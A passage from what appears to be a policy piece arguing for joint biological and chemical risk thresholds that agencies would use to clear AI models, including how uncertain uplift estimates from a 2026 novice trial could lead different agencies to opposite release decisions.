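A shared threshold would stop a developer from passing one body's test and failing another's. It might also improve the tests for chemicals. Sofi argues that developers have concentrated on pandemics and given much less attention to chemical attacks, which are easier to carry out. OPCW scientists could insist on a separate chemical threshold, with its own tests, before an agency cleared a model.

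For biology, the first version of a joint threshold will probably have to come from technical experts. At a meeting that NTI describes, biosecurity specialists and staff from AI safety institutes stressed the need to agree on which abilities pose unacceptable risks and to win political support for the definitions. The working group of evaluators will also separate help for people with little expertise from help that extends what a skilled person can do. A joint threshold should do the same, because testing each kind of help requires different test subjects.

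A joint threshold has to specify a number, how much uncertainty the testers may accept, and who pays for a larger trial if the first is inconclusive. Suppose every institution decided to stop a release when a model made novices at least twice as likely to complete a laboratory task. The 2026 trial with novices estimated this ratio at about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. An agency that used the central estimate would clear the models, while a more cautious one that used the top of the range would stop them.
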